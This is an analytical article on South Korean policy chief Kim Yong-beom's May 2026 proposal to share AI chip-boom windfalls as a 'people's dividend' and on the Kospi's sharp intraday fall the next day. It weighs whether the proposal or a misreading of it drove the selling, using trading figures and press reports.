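# How investors reacted to South Korea's AI people's dividend proposal

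## What Kim Yong-beom proposed, and the stock market it reached

Late on Monday 11 May 2026, Kim Yong-beom, policy chief to South Korea's president, published a long essay on Facebook about the effect of artificial intelligence on the country's economy. Korean chipmakers were earning record sums from the memory chips that AI data centres need, and Kim suggested returning part of the gains to all citizens. He provisionally called this *gungmin baedang*, or "people's dividend", though English-language reports mostly use "national dividend" or "citizen dividend". The next day the Kospi, South Korea's main stock index, fell by as much as 5.1% during trading before recovering part of the loss. Some people blamed the essay for the fall, some blamed a misunderstanding of it, and others pointed to causes unrelated to Kim.

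### The policy chief and his Facebook page

Kim is a career official who entered public service in 1987, worked at the finance ministry and the financial regulator, and had been vice finance minister before President Lee Jae Myung made him policy chief in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Lee appoints veteran economic bureaucrat as presidential policy chief* (2025). The job gave him oversight of economic, industrial and fiscal affairs. The Korea Times' *Presidential chief of staff for policy resigns amid criticism on economic policies* (2026) describes him as the "control tower" of the government's economic policy and attributes the president's confidence in him to his work on tariff negotiations with the United States. It also reports that he resigned at the end of August, after rows over high-risk stock funds and a housing tax plan. Bloomberg Law's *Korea Roils Market by Floating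 ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026) calls him an "influential policy adviser".

Kim also liked to think aloud in public. Shortly before the May post he had written another, "KOSPI 7,500 and at the Threshold of 10,000", arguing that the official growth statistics and revenue forecasts could not keep up with the chip boom and needed an overhaul. In July he wrote an essay on how the state should organise the AI market, covered in a Financial News article from that month, also titled *Kim Yong-beom* (2026). Investors and politicians had learned to read these posts for hints of what the government would do next. According to Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?*, his personal opinions were hard to tell from policy signals, and readers repeatedly confused the two.

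Even a well-informed investor could reasonably conclude both that no dividend policy existed yet and that one might be coming. The presidential office described the post as Kim's personal opinion, unrelated to any internal review. But the idea was close to President Lee's "AI basic society", a programme based on the worry that AI will raise profits while widening gaps in jobs and incomes. Lee had also said more than once that the country needs institutions to spread the gains from growth.

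### The argument of the post

Kim's essay, "A Country at a Different Level: Korea's Long-Term Strategy for the AI Era", is mostly about industry. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026), the fullest account in English, shows how much he needed to establish before he reached the dividend.

Kim started with demand for memory chips, which have long been a boom-and-bust business. He thought AI might break that pattern. The first wave of AI spending went into data centres for training models, but he argued that demand had since spread to the computers that run the models, AI agents, national "sovereign" AI systems and robots. In his account, each layer needs more memory than the one before and adds to the earlier demand instead of replacing it, and customers have to keep upgrading. He concluded that memory was turning from a commodity into strategic infrastructure.

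On the supply side, he saw Korea as a rare country with the whole chain at home: memory, batteries, displays, precision manufacturing, power equipment and factory automation. The United States leads in design but has limited manufacturing, while China has enormous manufacturing capacity but faces geopolitical distrust. If all this is right, Korea could change from a cyclical exporter into what Kim called a "technology monopoly economy", based on lasting scarcity and sustained excess profits.

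That condition is very uncertain, and Kim presented it that way. Park Su-young, an opposition lawmaker on the parliamentary finance committee, answered that the semiconductor industry is cyclical and that no one knows when this boom will end. Slow News' *Kim Yong-beom’s National Dividend Proposal Sparks Uproar*, a digest of the Korean press, mentions projections of a downturn from 2029. If the sceptics are right, the state will have a few years of unusually high revenue and then lose it, which is a poor basis for a permanent payment.

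But part of Kim's case holds despite the objection. He said that during the chip boom of 2021 and 2022, the government spent its excess tax revenue ad hoc, without setting principles beforehand. That seems a bad way to handle a windfall, whether or not one believes in a technology monopoly economy. If anything, a short boom makes it more urgent to agree on a rule before the money arrives.

Kim expected the profits to go mainly to shareholders of the memory companies, key engineers and people who own assets in the Seoul region. Much of the middle class would get only indirect benefits, such as a stronger won, limited public transfers and modest gains on assets they already own. He thought this would be unstable and also unfair, because the whole population, not just the companies, had built the industrial base behind the boom over half a century. He therefore argued that "a portion of these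 fruits should be structurally returned to all citizens".

Kim's model was Norway. In the 1990s, Kim said, Norway put its oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, and designed rules for returning the investment gains to society, turning a resource boom into a long-term asset. He conceded that Korea's situation is different in nature but did not dwell on the difference. It matters a good deal to shareholders, because Norway's oil belonged to the nation before anyone pumped it, while the profits of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix belong to the companies.

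As for what the money would do, Kim listed possibilities and declined to choose among them:

- start-up capital for young people
- a basic income for farming and fishing communities
- support for artists
- stronger pensions for the elderly
- education accounts to help people adapt to AI.

He also mentioned paying down the national debt or building up reserves in a fund like Norway's. He did not define the dividend as a cash payment. He wrote that the key was "not individual programs but the principle itself", and that without excess tax revenue the proposal was "a pipe dream".

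### Two ways to read it

The condition should have made clear where the money would come from. So should another passage, which Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026) quotes at length. In it, Kim says that if the boom leads to record excess tax revenue, how to use that money is a "design issue" the country should naturally consider. In both places where he identifies a source of funds in the post, it is tax that the state has already collected.

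Elsewhere, though, he wrote about profits, asking how "structural excess profits" could be "institutionalized in society". He said that Korea could become the first nation "to return AI-era excess profits to improve human lives". In a translation by the news agency AFP, he defended "using a portion of excess profits to ensure social stability" as a kind of maintenance cost for the system. A shareholder who read only these lines would probably not realize that the proposal would take no additional money from the companies.

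Kim's wording is most awkward where he states the condition for the dividend. He said the dividend is a pipe dream without excess *tax revenue*, then immediately added that it could be more irresponsible to let excess *profits* dissipate without a guiding principle. Translations of the second remark differ. Asia Business Daily uses "excess profits", while Financial News uses "the gains from those windfall profits", which is a little closer to tax receipts but still not very close.

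Journalists described the proposal differently even though they were working from the same post. AFP's report, published in The Star as *South Korea floats AI profit social tax as tech giants boom* (2026), said a top official had proposed a tax on AI profits. The Korea Herald's *Lee aide suggests sharing AI boom tax windfalls through ‘citizen dividend’* said he had suggested ways to redistribute potential excess tax revenue. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) gave both descriptions within a few lines, first saying the plan would return part of the companies' excess profits and then that it would redistribute excess tax revenue. The tax-revenue reading is the better one, and Kim confirmed it the next day. But his own wording had also supported the profits reading, and Slow News, which defends the substance of his idea, grants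 that the post was "open to misinterpretation".

### Profits, revenue and tax

An example shows the difference. Suppose a chipmaker earns 100 in a normal year and 300 in a boom year, and the government taxes profits at a flat 25%. Officials expected the company to earn 200 when they drew up the budget.

The company's *excess profits* are the 200 it earns above a normal year's profits. The government expected 50 in tax but collects 75, so its *excess tax revenue* is 25. A *windfall tax* would be an additional tax on the excess profits. At a rate of 20%, for example, it would raise another 40.

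| | Government spends its excess tax revenue | Government adds a windfall tax |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | 300 | 300 |
| Ordinary tax at 25% | 75 | 75 |
| Windfall tax | 0 | 40 |
| Left for the company and its shareholders | 225 | 185 |

In the first case the shareholders lose nothing, because the company owes 75 whether the government spends the money on a people's dividend, on roads or on old debts. In the second case they lose 40, nearly 18% of what they would otherwise have had. Kim proposed the first. Some of his sympathisers wanted to go further. According to Slow News's summary, an editorial in the newspaper Hankyoreh called for a debate on letting the public share in excess profits through funds or additional taxes.

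Excess tax revenue measures the error in a forecast. If the officials in the example had expected profits of 300, the excess would have been zero, even though the company would have paid the same tax. Kim's earlier post had called for better revenue forecasting, which would shrink the pool he now wanted to share. A lasting scheme would therefore need another measure, perhaps revenue above a long-run average.

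The sums involved in May were substantial but not vast. Slow News puts corporate tax revenue at 85 trillion won for 2025 and says it was likely to exceed 120 trillion in 2026. That would be a rise of at least 35 trillion won, or about 41%, which is around 670,000 won for each of some 52 million residents. Not all of that rise counts as excess tax revenue, because a budget can include expected growth. According to the same digest, the government had already earmarked the additional revenue for repaying public funds, reducing the national debt and financing a supplementary budget.

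Analysts expected Samsung Electronics alone to make an operating profit of 300 trillion won in 2026, more than eight times the expected rise in the whole country's corporate tax. The comparison is loose, because tax follows profit with a delay, but it shows why it mattered whether the proposal referred to extra tax or to profits. A claim on profits had no obvious upper limit, whereas the extra tax was tens of trillions of won that the state was going to receive anyway.

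Excess tax revenue later grew. In December, *‘K보너스’ 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나* (이, 2026) reported that the Future Fund, a planned government fund for this revenue, would hold more than 100 trillion won in spare money if parliament passed the law behind it. Kim Yong-beom's condition had looked like a serious hurdle in the spring, but by winter there was excess revenue to argue over.

### The Kospi before the post

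The Kospi had risen sharply before the proposal, from 2,399.49 at the end of 2024 to 4,214.17 at the end of 2025. According to AJP's *KOSPI posts world's fastest gains in 2025, but capital outflows cloud celebration* (2025), this 75.6% gain was the index's third-largest annual rise on record and the largest among major countries that year. Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Surges 75.6% This Year to Lead Major Markets* (2025) credits government measures to revitalise the capital market and companies' efforts to raise their value. By that account, the policies of Lee's government were part of the reason investors had been buying.

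In 2026 the index matched that gain in a little over four months. Reports from May put the rise for the year at between 77% and 86%, depending almost entirely on the date chosen. Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Closes at All-Time High After Surpassing 7,500 Mark* gives the Kospi's 7 May close as 7,490.05, which is 77.7% above the end of 2025. Financial News' *How High Will It Go?* (2026) gives the 11 May close, the last before Kim's post, as 7,822.24, which makes the gain 85.6%. By then, anyone who had held the index since the end of 2024 had more than tripled their money, before dividends.

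Nearly all of the difference between those two May figures arose on Monday 11 May, when the index jumped 4.32%, its fifth rise in a row. Buying was so heavy that at 9:29 a.m. the Korea Exchange triggered a "sidecar", which briefly halts computer-driven orders. Ordonez (2026), in *South Korean Shares Hit Record High on Chip Rally*, links the surge to gains in American chip stocks and to new trade data showing that Korean semiconductor exports in the first ten days of May were up almost 150% from a year earlier.

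The Kospi rose far more than any other large market. When its gain stood at 78%, Axios put Taiwan's main index second with 45% and the American S&P 500 at nearly 8%. Axios also pointed out a weakness, which was that so much of the Korean gain came from two companies. Samsung Electronics had risen 111% since the start of the year and passed a market value of $1 trillion, and SK Hynix had risen 144%. Together they made up more than 40% of the index.

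Those figures suggest that Samsung and SK Hynix account for roughly half of the Kospi's rise. They make up 40% of the index, which has risen 78%, and their own shares have gone up by between 111% and 144%. With that weight, a 10% drop in both stocks takes more than 4% off the Kospi even if no other share moves. News that threatened the two companies' profits therefore mattered to the whole market, as a threat to two American companies seldom would.

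Individual Korean investors were buying shares when the market was at its high. On 11 May they bought 2.87 trillion won more in shares than they sold, more than four times the net purchases of domestic institutions, according to Digital Today. Foreign investors had been selling. On 7 May, four days before Kim's post, they sold a net 8.5 trillion won of shares while the index was at a record.

Others also wanted a share of the chipmakers' money, and they did mean the profits. Samsung's union wanted 15% of operating profit set aside for bonuses, or 45 trillion won on the 300 trillion won forecast, and was threatening an 18-day strike from 21 May. Management had offered 10%. The two sides were due to resume talks on Tuesday 12 May, the first trading day after the post. In late April Moon Geum-ju, a lawmaker in the ruling Democratic Party, had argued that farmers and fishermen sacrificed for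 the semiconductor boom by accepting free-trade deals, and that a share of the benefits should return to rural communities.

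## The trading day of 12 May 2026

Kim published his post late on Monday night, and Korean media had reported it by 7:39 a.m. on Tuesday 12 May, more than an hour before trading began at 9 a.m. The market then rose before it fell. Some accounts get the timing wrong. Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Plunges... Foreign Media Cite Yongbum Kim's AI National Dividend Proposal* puts the sharp fall "immediately after" the post, and Seo (2026), in *KOSPI Ends Lower After Briefly Hitting 7,999*, dates the post to the day of the fall.

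### From the opening to the close

The Kospi opened at 7,953.41, up 1.68% from Monday's close of 7,822.24, and soon reached 7,999.67, just short of 8,000. Samsung Electronics climbed to 291,500 won and SK Hynix to 1,967,000 won, both all-time highs according to Asia Business Daily.

At 9:55 a.m. the index stood at 7,922.08, still up 1.28%. Financial News' *KOSPI Holds in the 7,900 Range Ahead of 8,000* (2026) shows that some of the early gains had already been lost by then. Samsung was up only 0.18%, compared with about 2% at its high. Property, utility, construction and brokerage shares were down by between 1.7% and 2.5%, but SK Hynix was still up 2.71% and Hyundai Motor 5.26%.

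Heavy selling began at around 10 a.m. and took the index down to 7,421.71. The market reports do not give the time of the low, but it came before 1:30 p.m., by which time the index was back at 7,632.12, according to *KOSPI Falls to as Low as 7,421, Trades Around 7,630* (Lim, 2026). Financial News published its 9:55 snapshot at 10:29, half an hour into the selling, under a headline that still described the Kospi as holding in the 7,900 range.

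The index closed at 7,643.15, 11 points above its 1:30 p.m. level. Asia Business Daily describes losses widening again during the afternoon, but about 95% of the index's net recovery from the day's low had happened by 1:30, with two hours of trading left. Over those two hours, Samsung cut its loss from 3.68% to 2.28%, while the other big chipmaker, SK Hynix, saw its loss grow from 0.69% to 2.39%.

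The Kospi opened at 7,953.41, which is Monday's close plus the 131.17-point gain reported in both Lim's report and Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index closes at 7,643.15* (2026). Both articles give the opening level as 7,593.41, with two digits swapped. That figure would mean the index opened almost 3% down, which would make the day look like a straightforward overnight reaction to the post.

On Wednesday 13 May the Kospi opened lower again but rebounded to close at a record high, according to Asia Business Daily's *Started Lower, Then Rebounded* (2026). The market recovered all of Tuesday's close-to-close loss in one session.

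### How far the market fell

The size of the fall depends on the starting point.

| | Kospi | Change from Monday's close | Change from Tuesday's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's close | 7,822.24 | | |
| Tuesday's opening | 7,953.41 | +1.68% | |
| Peak | 7,999.67 | +2.27% | |
| Low | 7,421.71 | −5.12% | −7.22% |
| 1:30 p.m. | 7,632.12 | −2.43% | −4.59% |
| Close | 7,643.15 | −2.29% | −4.46% |

Bloomberg's 5.1% is the intraday fall from the previous close, the usual base for a daily change. At its low, the index was 400.53 points below Monday's close. By the end of the day it had regained 221.44 points, or about 55% of the loss.

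The market fell 577.96 points, or 7.2%, from the day's high to its low, and regained only 38% of that loss by the close. Korean closing reports mostly led with the final change of about 2.3%, or with the two extremes, 7,999 and 7,421. All these figures are correct, but the 7.2% fall is more than three times the final change, so a reader who saw only one headline could get a very different idea of the day.

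The Kospi rose 324.24 points on Monday. At its low on Tuesday, it had lost all of that gain and a further 76 points, but it recovered to close with 145 points of the gain, a little under half.

### The missing times

The day's market reports don't give the exact time of Bloomberg's first headline or of Kim's clarification that he meant existing tax revenue and not a new tax, but they narrow down the timing.

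Bloomberg's story *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI*, as posted on Bloomberg Tax, has "(2)" in its title, marking a second update. It is timestamped 4:16 p.m. UTC on 12 May, which was 1:16 a.m. on 13 May in Seoul, almost ten hours after the close. It covers the fall, the clarification and the partial recovery, so traders could not have read it that morning. Korean newspapers also quoted an earlier Bloomberg story, but it already described extreme volatility in Korean shares, so Bloomberg wrote it after prices had begun to swing. Bloomberg may have sent a bare headline before that. If it did, the Korean reports do not include the time.

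Bloomberg reports that the Kospi sank, Kim clarified his remarks, and the index then pared its losses. If that order is right, Kim probably spoke before 1:30 p.m., when most of the recovery was over. GMT8 Press' *Pricing logic changes! South Korea faces the "side effects" of AI prosperity* puts the clarification in the afternoon, which would narrow the time to between noon and about 1:30 p.m. However, the article gets Kim's name wrong and deserves little weight on the timing.

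The presidential office issued its own "personal opinion" statement no later than about 5:20 p.m., when Asia Business Daily apparently published *Presidential Office on Kim Yongbeom's National Dividend Proposal*. The statement may have come out while the market was still open.

### Which shares fell

On the main board, 733 stocks fell, 146 rose and 20 ended unchanged, according to Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Closes Down Over 2% at 7,640* (2026).

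Samsung closed at 279,000 won, down 2.28% for the day, and SK Hynix closed at 1,835,000 won, down 2.39%. Both losses were almost the same as the index's. Samsung ended the day 4.3% below the record price it had reached that morning, and SK Hynix ended 6.7% below its own.

Several other sectors did worse than the chipmakers. Securities firms, which had already fallen early in the day, lost 6.25%, construction 5.0%, electricity and gas 3.86% and chemicals 3.59%. The electrical and electronics sector, which includes both chipmakers, fell 2.29%, the same as the Kospi. Telecommunications rose 3.64%, and transport and pharmaceuticals rose slightly.

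Among the large companies, the battery maker LG Energy Solution lost 5.34% and SK Square, a holding company with a big stake in SK Hynix, lost 5.14%. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which makes electronic components, gained 6.44%, and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries gained 3.21%. Hyundai Motor lost its morning gain and ended flat, Digital Today reports.

The Kosdaq, the index of smaller and younger companies, moved similarly. It opened up 0.63%, was up 0.88% at 9:55, and closed down 2.32% at 1,179.29. Shares in chip equipment and battery-material companies fell sharply, including Wonik IPS (down 11.72%) and Ecopro BM (down 7.43%). Several biotechnology shares rose, including LegoChem Bioscience (up 10.48%).

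The won weakened by about 1% against the dollar. Reported rates late in the day ranged from 1,487.7 to 1,490.0 won per dollar, probably because they were taken at different times.

### Who bought and who sold

Individual Koreans bought nearly everything that foreign investors and domestic institutions sold. The table gives running totals of net buying (+) and net selling (−) on the main board, in trillions of won. It combines the two Financial News snapshots with Asia Business Daily's closing figures, and corrects the 1:30 p.m. totals for foreigners and individuals, which Financial News printed ten times too small.

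| | 9:55 a.m. | 1:30 p.m. | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | −2.00 | −5.00 | −5.63 |
| Domestic institutions | +0.50 | +0.07 | −1.21 |
| Individuals | +1.47 | +4.84 | +6.68 |

Foreign investors sold a net 2 trillion won of shares in the first 55 minutes, while the index was still up. They sold another 3 trillion won by 1:30 p.m. and comparatively little after that. Institutions bought in the morning, had bought and sold roughly equal amounts by 1:30 p.m., and then sold in the last two hours, when the index changed little.

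Programme trades, which are automated orders for whole baskets of shares, made up a good part of the selling, at a net 3.3 trillion won. Almost all of this was "non-arbitrage" selling, meaning that the sellers were not exploiting a price gap between shares and futures. On the Kosdaq, however, foreigners were the only net buyers, with purchases of about 510 billion won.

The tenfold error recurs across reports and makes the foreign selling look trivial. Financial News' closing report puts foreign selling at 5.6 trillion won in its headline and 660.77 billion in its text. Seo's evening report, which cites the Korea Exchange for the index levels, gives 513.96 billion. Koreans count large sums in *eok*, units of 100 million, and 51,396 eok is 5.14 trillion won, ten times Seo's figure. Someone probably dropped a zero when converting the figures into English.

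Other figures confirm that trillions are right. Financial News itself put foreign net selling at 2 trillion won as of 9:55 a.m., so a total of 500 billion by 1:30 p.m. would mean foreigners had bought back most of those shares during the plunge. Seo also puts foreign net selling over the four sessions from 7 to 12 May at 1.93 trillion won, but Financial News (2026) reported at the time that foreigners sold more than 7 trillion on 7 May alone. A later Financial News (2026) report said they sold 35.5 trillion won in the eight sessions from 7 to 18 May, or about 4.4 trillion a day.

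Besides missing a zero, the figure of 660.77 billion won seems to contain a second mistake. Every share sold has a buyer, so the net figures for the three reported groups must add up to zero, apart from a small remainder for companies and other investors that the press leaves out. With the zero restored, foreign sales of 6.61 trillion won and institutional sales of 1.21 trillion exceed individual purchases of 6.68 trillion by more than a trillion. If the first digit should be a 5, as the headline suggests, the gap shrinks to 0.14 trillion, close to the remainder in Asia Business Daily's figures.

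The totals vary even among reports that use the right scale. Asia Business Daily reports that foreigners sold 5.63 trillion won of shares and Digital Today gives 5.65 trillion, while Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Falls 2.3% to 7,643 After Nearly Touching 8,000* gives 6.62 trillion. That article also gives higher totals for institutions and individuals, and its figures balance, so it may count more trading, such as deals outside the regular session. The most widely reported figure is 5.6 trillion won (about $3.8 billion), roughly 8% of the 66.6 trillion won of shares traded.

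### The $300 billion

Soobin (2026), in the blog post *KOSPI Plummets at the Doorstep of 8,000*, says the Kospi's 5.1% fall wiped out more than $300 billion. GMT8 Press makes the same claim but gives the loss as $35 billion a few paragraphs later.

The first figure can be checked against the combined value of the Kospi and Kosdaq, which Daily Woody (2026), a market blog, puts at 7,088 trillion won, or about $4.75 trillion, at the close on 11 May. A 5.12% fall in that total is about $243 billion, which is if anything too high for the Kospi alone because it includes the Kosdaq's companies. The loss passes $300 billion only when measured from the morning's peak to the low, which gives a fall of 7.2%, or around $350 billion. By the close, the loss since Monday was about $109 billion.

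Writers who applied the $300 billion figure to the Korean market were probably repeating a figure for a different group of companies. NDTV's *Why Global Semiconductor Stocks Lost Nearly $300 Billion* uses it for chip companies around the world, including Micron, SanDisk, Nvidia and AMD, whose shares fell between 0.75% and 3.3%. Soobin's list of sources includes an Investing.com headline about $300 billion that refers to "Samsung and chip stocks" and doesn't mention the Kospi.

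## The view that the proposal frightened investors

Many reports that blame Kim's post for the fall trace back to Bloomberg. Its 12 May story, in the version on Bloomberg Tax, said the post "fueled sharp swings" in Korean shares as investors tried to work out how far the proposal went, and that the losses shrank after Kim explained that he meant excess tax revenue. Bloomberg did not present the post as the only cause. Its coverage also discussed the market's dependence on Samsung and SK Hynix, the strain of the year's rally and selling by foreigners, according to Asia Business Daily.

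### How Bloomberg's story changed

Parts of Bloomberg's earlier versions survive in the Korean press. Asia Business Daily quoted one in which Kim wanted a dividend "funded by profits" from the AI industry. In the later version he wanted to pay for it "using taxes on AI profits". The later wording is more accurate, though a reader could still take it to mean a new tax before reaching Kim's explanation. Bloomberg also seems to have softened its claim about the market, from saying the post "triggered" the volatility to saying it "fueled" it. But the earlier wording was translated into Korean and back, so translation alone may explain the difference.

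The headlines changed too. Best Practice AI's *Expert Q&A*, an answer page with a long list of news sources, includes four from Bloomberg:

- "Top South Korea Policymaker Floats Paying All Citizens a Share of AI Profits"
- "Korean Stocks Swing as Policymaker Mulls AI Dividend"
- "Korea Roils Markets by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI Tax"
- "Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' from AI"

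This order is probably right, but it is a guess because the page gives no times. Only the "Share of AI Profits" headline leaves out the stock market, which suggests that Bloomberg wrote it before the fall became the main news. Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Protests Bloomberg's "Distorted Reporting on AI National Dividend"* gives the same order, saying that Bloomberg first reported a dividend "using AI profits" and later connected it with the drop in the two chipmakers' shares. Bloomberg corrected its reporting later in May.

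Other outlets repeated the account, but this adds little evidence. Tom's Hardware credits Bloomberg, and Minseung Kang's *Bloomberg Says Kospi Whipsawed by ‘AI Citizen Dividend’ Remarks* summarises Bloomberg's report. Semafor says the idea "spooked investors", and Kaohoon International's *South Korean Stocks Drop Sharply* says investors at first suspected a new tax on corporate profits. The relevant passages in these two articles don't name an investor who sold for that reason. Remarks by people who work in the market are more useful.

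### From surprise to selling

Put together, the case against the post goes like this:

1. A powerful official said something investors had not expected.
2. It was unclear whether he wanted to share out tax revenue or company profits.
3. Investors who feared for the profits sold, and the two chipmakers pulled the index down.
4. Kim ruled out a new tax, and the index recovered part of its loss.

According to Razomua's *Facebook Post Crashed South Korean Kospi by 5%*, Homin Lee, a strategist at the Swiss bank Lombard Odier, said the decline was so quick that Kim's unexpected comment must have triggered it. His reasoning has some merit, because investors who have just learned of a possible tax want to sell before everyone else does, while those who merely think shares have become expensive can sell over days.

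The speed of the fall is still weak evidence of which news, if any, caused it. Markets can also drop quickly because of automated selling, or because investors who borrowed to buy shares have to sell when prices fall. The market reports don't show how fast the fall was because they don't give the time of the low, though someone watching live prices would have known.

A comparison with 7 May gives Lee's inference some support. Foreigners sold more than 7 trillion won of shares that day, and the Kospi still closed at a record. On 12 May they sold less, about 5.6 trillion won, but the index dropped 7.2% from its peak to its low. The amount of foreign selling can't explain the difference by itself. Investors on 12 May were evidently willing to buy only at much lower prices, and worrying news is one possible reason.

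Chaiwon Lee of Life Asset Management pointed to the proposal's scope, because Kim had at first seemed to include company profits. This is the most persuasive part of the case, since Kim's own wording allowed that reading and investors didn't have to be careless to reach it. A month later, Yoon and Jeon (2026) reported in *Mixed signals on 'excess profits' sow confusion* that the president and his ministers were still switching between "excess profit" and "excess tax revenue".

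Yoon Joonwon of DS Asset Management added that a narrow rally makes investors uneasy. In this rally, according to Korea Economic Daily, the Kospi rose 18.5% from the start of May to the close on 11 May, while Samsung rose 29.5% and SK Hynix 46.2%. Only two of 26 industries, semiconductors and cars, beat the index. Investors in the Korean market were relying on a few companies to keep rising, and Kim had just written about sharing the gains of the two most important.

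Yoon's point makes the case more modest and more believable. The post could have set off the 5% fall without being alarming enough to cause one in a calm market, because it only had to give nervous holders, many of them with large profits, a reason to sell that morning.

### How much fear would it take?

Share prices could have fallen even if investors thought a windfall tax was unlikely. In the earlier example, an extra 20% tax on excess profits cost shareholders nearly 18% of what they would otherwise have had. If investors thought such a tax had a one-in-eight chance of becoming permanent, the company's shares should fall by about 2.2%, close to the 2.3% and 2.4% that Samsung and SK Hynix lost by the end of the day.

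The tax rate is invented, so the match doesn't prove that the proposal caused the closing loss, but it does show that even a fairly small perceived chance of the tax could explain a loss of this size. The low point is harder to justify. For a 5% fall in the chipmakers, investors would have to see a chance of more than one in four, which seems high for a Facebook essay with no bill behind it. If the post did cause the whole intraday fall, some sellers were probably reacting to falling prices rather than to a considered estimate of the tax.

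Douglas Kim, an analyst of Korean shares, makes the same two judgements in *"National Dividend" For Excess Profits from Korean AI/Semiconductor Companies?* (2026). Kim blames the 2.3% fall mainly on worries about the dividend (and misdates it to Monday). Kim also thinks the government is highly unlikely to pay out the companies' excess profits within one or two years, but that something similar could happen in five to ten. These views are consistent because a share's price depends on profits many years ahead.

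Korean shares had also reacted to a politician's words about tax before. In July 2025 the government proposed lowering the holding in a single stock at which investors must pay capital gains tax from 5 billion won to 1 billion. On 11 September President Lee declined to drop the plan outright at a press conference, and the market gave up part of that day's gains, as Bloomberg's *Kospi Pares Gains as Lee Stops Short of Dropping Tax-Hike Plan* (2025) reported. This precedent makes a reaction to Kim's post plausible, but not one of 5%, because the market moved much less in September even though that plan was a formal proposal to tax shareholders directly.

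The recovery on 12 May would support this view if it began after the official responsible said there would be no new tax, because shares that fell on fear of a tax should rise when that fear is removed. English-speaking traders could read the clarification in Newsquawk's one-line headline, *South Korean policy chief Kim says AI citizen dividend*. But the copy on Newsquawk's website shows no time, so it is impossible to tell whether the rebound began before or after the clarification. Kang Jin-hyuk, a researcher at Shinhan Investment & Securities whom Financial News quoted that afternoon, had a simpler explanation, which was that the price had dropped too far and bargain hunters came in.

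### Why did the market wait until ten?

The main objection to this view is that the market didn't fall as soon as trading began, even though the more frightening interpretation of the proposal had already reached Korean readers. Asia Business Daily's early-morning report on the post had "AI Excess Profits" in its headline. Yet the market opened higher, stayed close to a record for the first hour, and didn't plunge until around 10 a.m.

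A defender of this account can reply that the news reached different people at different times. Foreign investors may not have read Kim's Facebook page or the Korean papers, and may have learned of the proposal only when English headlines appeared. The timing fits this reasonably well, since ten in the morning in Seoul is nine in Hong Kong and Singapore, where many international funds have their Asian offices.

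The identity of the sellers also fits this view. Between 9:55 a.m. and 1:30 p.m., foreigners sold a net 3 trillion won of shares. Domestic institutions, which did not need a translation, sold only about 0.4 trillion won in the same period. Individual Koreans bought nearly all the shares sold.

The pace of the selling fits less well. Foreigners had already sold 2 trillion won, or about 36 billion won a minute, by 9:55, before the supposed news arrived. Over the next three and a half hours they averaged about 14 billion a minute. So the day's totals, which show foreigners as the main sellers, can't be used as evidence that English headlines prompted the selling. The reply could still be right, because trading is usually busiest just after the opening and the later average could hide a burst of selling at 10 a.m.

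Large foreign funds were probably not so poorly informed, either. A fund with billions of dollars in Samsung shares would normally have Korean-speaking staff, or at least a broker in Seoul who passes on the morning's news. A better reply might be that they knew of the post but ignored it until an international news agency treated it as policy. Traders treat a Bloomberg headline about a "top policymaker" as news even when the underlying essay is twelve hours old, because they expect other traders to react to the headline.

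Either version needs three records to back it up:

- the time of the first English headline, to the minute
- prices and foreign trades minute by minute around 10 a.m.
- the time of Kim's clarification, to test whether the rebound followed it.

The delayed-news argument would be strong if Bloomberg's headline came out just before foreign selling jumped, say at 9:58 with the jump at 9:59. If the headline came out at 10:20, the market was already falling for some other reason. News services and exchanges record these times, but the day's press coverage doesn't include them. Razomua says that word of the post began to spread at around 10 a.m., which would support the argument, but it gives no source, and the writer may have inferred the time from when the market fell.

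Bloomberg's "Share of AI Profits" headline, the best clue available, did not mention falling shares, so an English report could have come before the plunge. It is not known whether one did.

### The opposition's charge

Politicians from the main opposition People Power Party, who were campaigning for local elections, were certain that the proposal had frightened investors. Their leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, told a party election event that the government wanted to take money companies had earned and redistribute it, and asked, "isn't that something only the Communist Party does?" The lawmaker Park Su-young called it a "socialist-style distribution" of profits. Financial News also quotes Park asking where companies would find money for future investment if unions and the public took their operating profits.

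Other critics focused more on investment. In Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Policy Chief’s ‘National Dividend’ Proposal*, the lawmaker Choi Eun-seok argued that chipmakers must make huge, risky investments to survive, and that companies would hear Kim's message as a warning that the state will take more whenever they succeed. Song Eon-seok, the party's floor leader, said that repeated "anti-market messages" from such an influential official would put global investors off Korea. Choi told Kim to resign, and Song told the president to dismiss him.

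Jang's charge misdescribes the proposal, which would have taken nothing further from companies. Choi and Song make a better argument, since an official's attitude to profits can worry shareholders even when the official has no tax in mind. But they offer little evidence that shareholders were worried for this reason. Choi's claim that the market "responded immediately" is off by about an hour of trading. Choi also relied on foreign media for the claim that investors saw a new policy risk, so the argument again depends on Bloomberg.

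The opposition's version also goes further than Bloomberg's, and the trading is less consistent with it. A clarification about tax revenue could calm investors who feared a windfall tax, but it would do much less to reassure those who had concluded that the government was hostile to business. Yet the Kospi closed at a record the next day. And while foreigners were selling on the main board on 12 May, they were net buyers of about 510 billion won of shares on the Kosdaq, which investors who have lost confidence in a country would not usually do.

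## The view that a misreading frightened investors, and the government's clarifications

Bloomberg and the presidential office agreed that investors had been unsure whether Kim wanted to distribute company profits or tax revenue. Bloomberg attributed the confusion to Kim's post, while the office later blamed Bloomberg's report. If the office was right, the people's dividend was harmless to shareholders, and those who sold on 12 May were reacting to a plan Kim had never proposed.

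### Kim and the president respond

On 12 May Kim told several news outlets that he meant tax revenue, not company profits, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Lee Says Kim's AI Dividend Proposal Was About Extra Tax Revenue*. Slow Letter, the Slow News digest, reports that he told a journalist from the conservative newspaper Chosun Ilbo that the proposal "isn't about raising taxes".

In its notice that day, the presidential office called the post a personal opinion, unrelated to any internal discussion or review, and did not mention where the money would come from. An investor who saw both statements would have learned that Kim wanted no new tax and that the government was not working on his idea.

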